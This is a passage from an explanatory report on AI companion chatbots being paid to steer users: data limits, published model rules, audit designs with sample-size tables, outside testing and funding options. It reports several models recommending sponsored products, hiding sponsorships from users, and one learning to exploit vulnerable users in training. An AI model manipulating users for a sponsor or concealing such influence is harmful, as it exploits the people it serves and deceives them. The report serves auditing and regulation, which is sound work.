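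Limits on stored personal data would protect users' privacy more than they would protect users from persuasion, because in the largest trials, having such data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

Operators can fairly object that a companion needs a memory, since few people would want to explain their divorce again in every conversation. The law could let the companion use this memory in conversation but forbid the operator to use it for advertising, pricing or keeping subscribers. Deleting only the labels describing a user's emotions would achieve little, because an operator that kept the chats could recreate the labels by running a classifier again. It would be safer to deny the advertising system any access to stored chats and let auditors check the access records.

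Data limits should also survive the sale of a company. Each user's chats could stay locked until she logged in and chose to move, download or delete them, rather than passing to the buyer automatically, as adults' chats on Character.AI will. Active users would lose almost nothing, and the buyer would never see the chats of someone who had left years ago and forgotten the app. Creditors might get less money, but lenders would know in advance not to count on selling people's conversations.

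### Models that refuse to work against the user

A companion cannot steer a user for a sponsor if its model refuses. Some developers now publish rules about this. Under *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, operators may restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should never manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions.

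OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules above an operator's instructions, and an operator's instructions above a user's. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. For its own products, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI will never use its instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose, and that it aims to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue.

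OpenAI's promises about its own products do not bind companies that build companions on its technology. OpenAI encourages these operators to follow the same principles but does not require them to. Operators can also override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's ban on manipulation and its usage policies still apply, but a friendly recommendation for a slightly worse supplement might not break them.

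Published rules are also only partly effective. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and has released tests that measure how closely they follow it. Training can probably protect desperate users, as Claude Opus 4.5's results in the payday loan test suggest, but the same model still talked people into sponsored e-books.

Training a model to obey operators can make it harder for users to protect themselves. In tests by Maier and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when customers asked it to ignore the sponsorship instruction, more than any of the other 11 models. The researchers attribute this to how closely the model follows the ranking of instructions. A user's request may not be enough to prevent steering, so a rule against it needs to rank above the operator's instructions.

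An operator that dislikes a model's rules can choose another model or retrain one it has downloaded. Developers can also change their minds. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that Google's search results, Facebook and Instagram had once been free of ads. It advised readers not to put much trust in OpenAI's statement that it was not interested in advertising. ChatGPT began showing ads 15 months later. Voluntary rules would be more reliable if regulators or app stores required every companion to pass the same tests, whichever model it used.

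### How to audit a companion

An auditor can test for steering by running the same conversations with and without the sponsor's instruction, keeping everything else the same, including the model, persona and stored memories. The auditor then compares how often the companion recommends the sponsor's product.

Because models can give different answers to the same message, the auditor needs many runs. The approximate number for each version is:

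n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of runs that recommend the product without the instruction, and p₂ is the share with it. With the factor 7.85, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 runs.

| Recommended without the instruction | Recommended with it | Runs per version, one brand | Runs per version and brand, 50 brands |
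|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 | about 170 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,100 | about 2,400 |
| 20% | 21% | about 26,000 | about 56,000 |

The last column applies when the auditor does not know who the sponsor is. If the auditor tested 50 brands and none had paid, a 5% false-alarm rate for each would still produce two or three false alarms on average. The auditor can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for each brand, but that takes more than twice as many runs. A public register of sponsors would make the stricter test unnecessary.

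Testing many different conversations, each with and without the condition being studied, is better than repeating one conversation eighty times, which would reveal little about any other conversation. Maier and colleagues used this paired method to test the effect of requesting a neutral comparison table. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the request, and in 6 pairs only with it. The other pairs had the same result both times, so they provide no evidence of a difference.

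The simulated users need to vary too. When Maier and colleagues raised the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations of the expensive flight rose by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by no more than 7 points. An audit that used only rich or only poor customers would have given a very misleading estimate of how often the model recommends the expensive flight.

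For companions, the auditor should also vary the user's emotional state. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that writes test messages as a particular shopper with a family, budget and worries. Some of the messages express distress or insecurity, to check whether a shopping agent exploits it. An auditor could write a calm and a desperate version of the sleepless user and run each with and without the sponsor's instruction. A larger effect of the instruction on the desperate version would show that distress made the steering stronger. Detecting this would take about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

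Small mistakes in scoring can ruin an audit. In an early attempt by Maier and colleagues, the judge model had access to the tested model's private reasoning. When the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge model counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. As a result, the measured share of replies that hid the sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Auditors should therefore save all replies so that others can rescore them.

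### Testing from outside

Outsiders usually cannot switch off a sponsor's instruction. They could try comparing a companion with the same model accessed through its API, the connection that software developers use. But this comparison may be unreliable, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found for general assistants. The researchers put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through both the public website and the API. On average, the website and API shared only 12.0% of the web domains they displayed for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini.

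ChatGPT's website also recommended different products when asked the same question twice. The two sets of products overlapped by 18% on average, about as much as two lists of three products with one in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. Still, an outsider who saw a brand in one answer and not in another would learn very little about whether anyone had paid to have it recommended.

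Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked every question in a new, logged-out session on the two chatbots' websites. This method is sensible for testing a general assistant, but it would miss any steering that depends on months of conversation with one user.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. European regulators will soon have more information about it, because the designation requires independent audits and access to data for researchers. Smaller companion apps do not face these duties.

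### Slow influence and inside access

Even an auditor who can switch off the sponsor's instruction may miss influence that builds up slowly. Suppose a companion has praised a sponsor's supplement to a user every evening for three months. The auditor copies her history into two versions of the companion, one with the instruction and one without, and has her ask each for help with sleep. Both recommend the supplement because the stored notes list it as something that works for her. The test finds no difference, although the sponsored praise influenced both answers.

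Qiu and Mei argue that detecting a companion's influence on its user requires studies of people over time. A test that starts with an empty history would not be enough, because one evening's remark may have no measurable effect. A scripted user also doesn't form habits or come to believe that she cannot sleep without help.

Regulators could require operators to make such studies possible. An operator that ran promotions would have to withhold them from a random group of users for a year, without changing anything else in the app for that group, and an auditor would compare what the two groups bought and wanted. Detecting a rise in buyers from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 users per group, a small number for an app with millions.

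Inside access would also help auditors find the cause of any difference:

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, with every past version | Instructions to favour a sponsor, including deleted ones | A preference trained into the model |
| Conversation logs | Whether recommendations changed when a sponsor's contract began | Why they changed |
| Search ranking scores | Whether payments moved a sponsor's article up the results | Bias in how the model summarises the article |
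| Training rewards and data | Whether the operator rewarded sales, long chats or users' approval | What the model actually learned from them |

Training records are especially important because a model can learn to exploit vulnerable users without being told to, as one did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Operators will object that these records contain trade secrets and users' most private conversations. Auditors can work under confidentiality rules and can often run their analysis on the operator's computers, taking away only totals. They should still examine some real conversations, with users' permission where possible. Otherwise, an operator that recognised the auditor's test accounts could turn off promotions for those accounts alone.

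### Who would pay for companions without advertising?

Snyder warns that subscriptions and sales to businesses may not bring in enough to keep chatbots widely affordable. The advertising industry stands to gain from this argument, but Character.AI's finances suggest that it has some merit. In 2026, the company's computing cost about 35 cents per user per month and its revenue was about 27 cents, assuming it still had the 20 million monthly users it claimed in 2025.

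At that cost, a $9.99 subscription would pay for the computing of about 20 users, assuming an app store kept 30% of the price. The company would therefore need one user in 20 to subscribe just to cover its computing bill, before paying any staff or lawyers. The best available estimate, though weak, is that fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe. Free companions without advertising might therefore be feasible, but the margin is thin. A ban on paid replies need not end free access, because operators could also show labelled ads beside the conversation.

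Each way of paying for a companion leaves someone with a reason to influence its users:

| Source of money | Who pays | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Some or all users | To make leaving hard, and to sell extras |
| Labelled ads beside replies | Advertisers | To prolong chats and learn more about users |
| Public provision | Taxpayers | To save money or promote the government's views |
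| Companions on the user's own device | Users, who buy the hardware | To build in preferences before the user installs it |

If subscriptions remove ads, as the more expensive ones do on ChatGPT, the ads all go to people who cannot afford one. The sock-puppet audit suggests that the poorer people in this group see more ads. An operator that shows no ads to any user, such as Anthropic, avoids this division but has to find the money elsewhere.

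A public library or health service could offer a companion for free. At Character.AI's cost per user, computing for a million people would come to about $4.2 million a year. No sponsor would be involved, but users would be confiding in a public body. The law would have to keep their conversations from the police, welfare offices and ministers, and an independent board would have to control the system prompt. A health service with a tight budget might also be tempted to replace therapists with the companion.

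A companion that runs on the user's phone or laptop can keep conversations off the operator's servers. The operator pays nothing for replies, so it has less need for advertising. Auditing is also much easier, because anyone can run the same model thousands of times to test it.

The app's maker could still put a sponsor's instruction in the system prompt, and small models often follow such instructions. In tests by Maier and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a good laptop, recommended the expensive sponsored flight 81% of the time. The similarly small Phi-4-mini did so only 17% of the time, so the choice of model makes a big difference. Users would be better protected if they could read and change the system prompt.

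Sellers can still influence a companion that runs on the user's own device if it searches the web. Qiu and Mei cite research in which website owners made their pages up to 40% more visible in AI answers by adding things like quotations and statistics.

Running a companion at home has other drawbacks. If nobody else can see the conversation, nobody else can notice that a user is in danger, so the software has to recognise a crisis and suggest help. The best models also need far more computing power than a phone has, and people who cannot afford a subscription are unlikely to own a powerful laptop.
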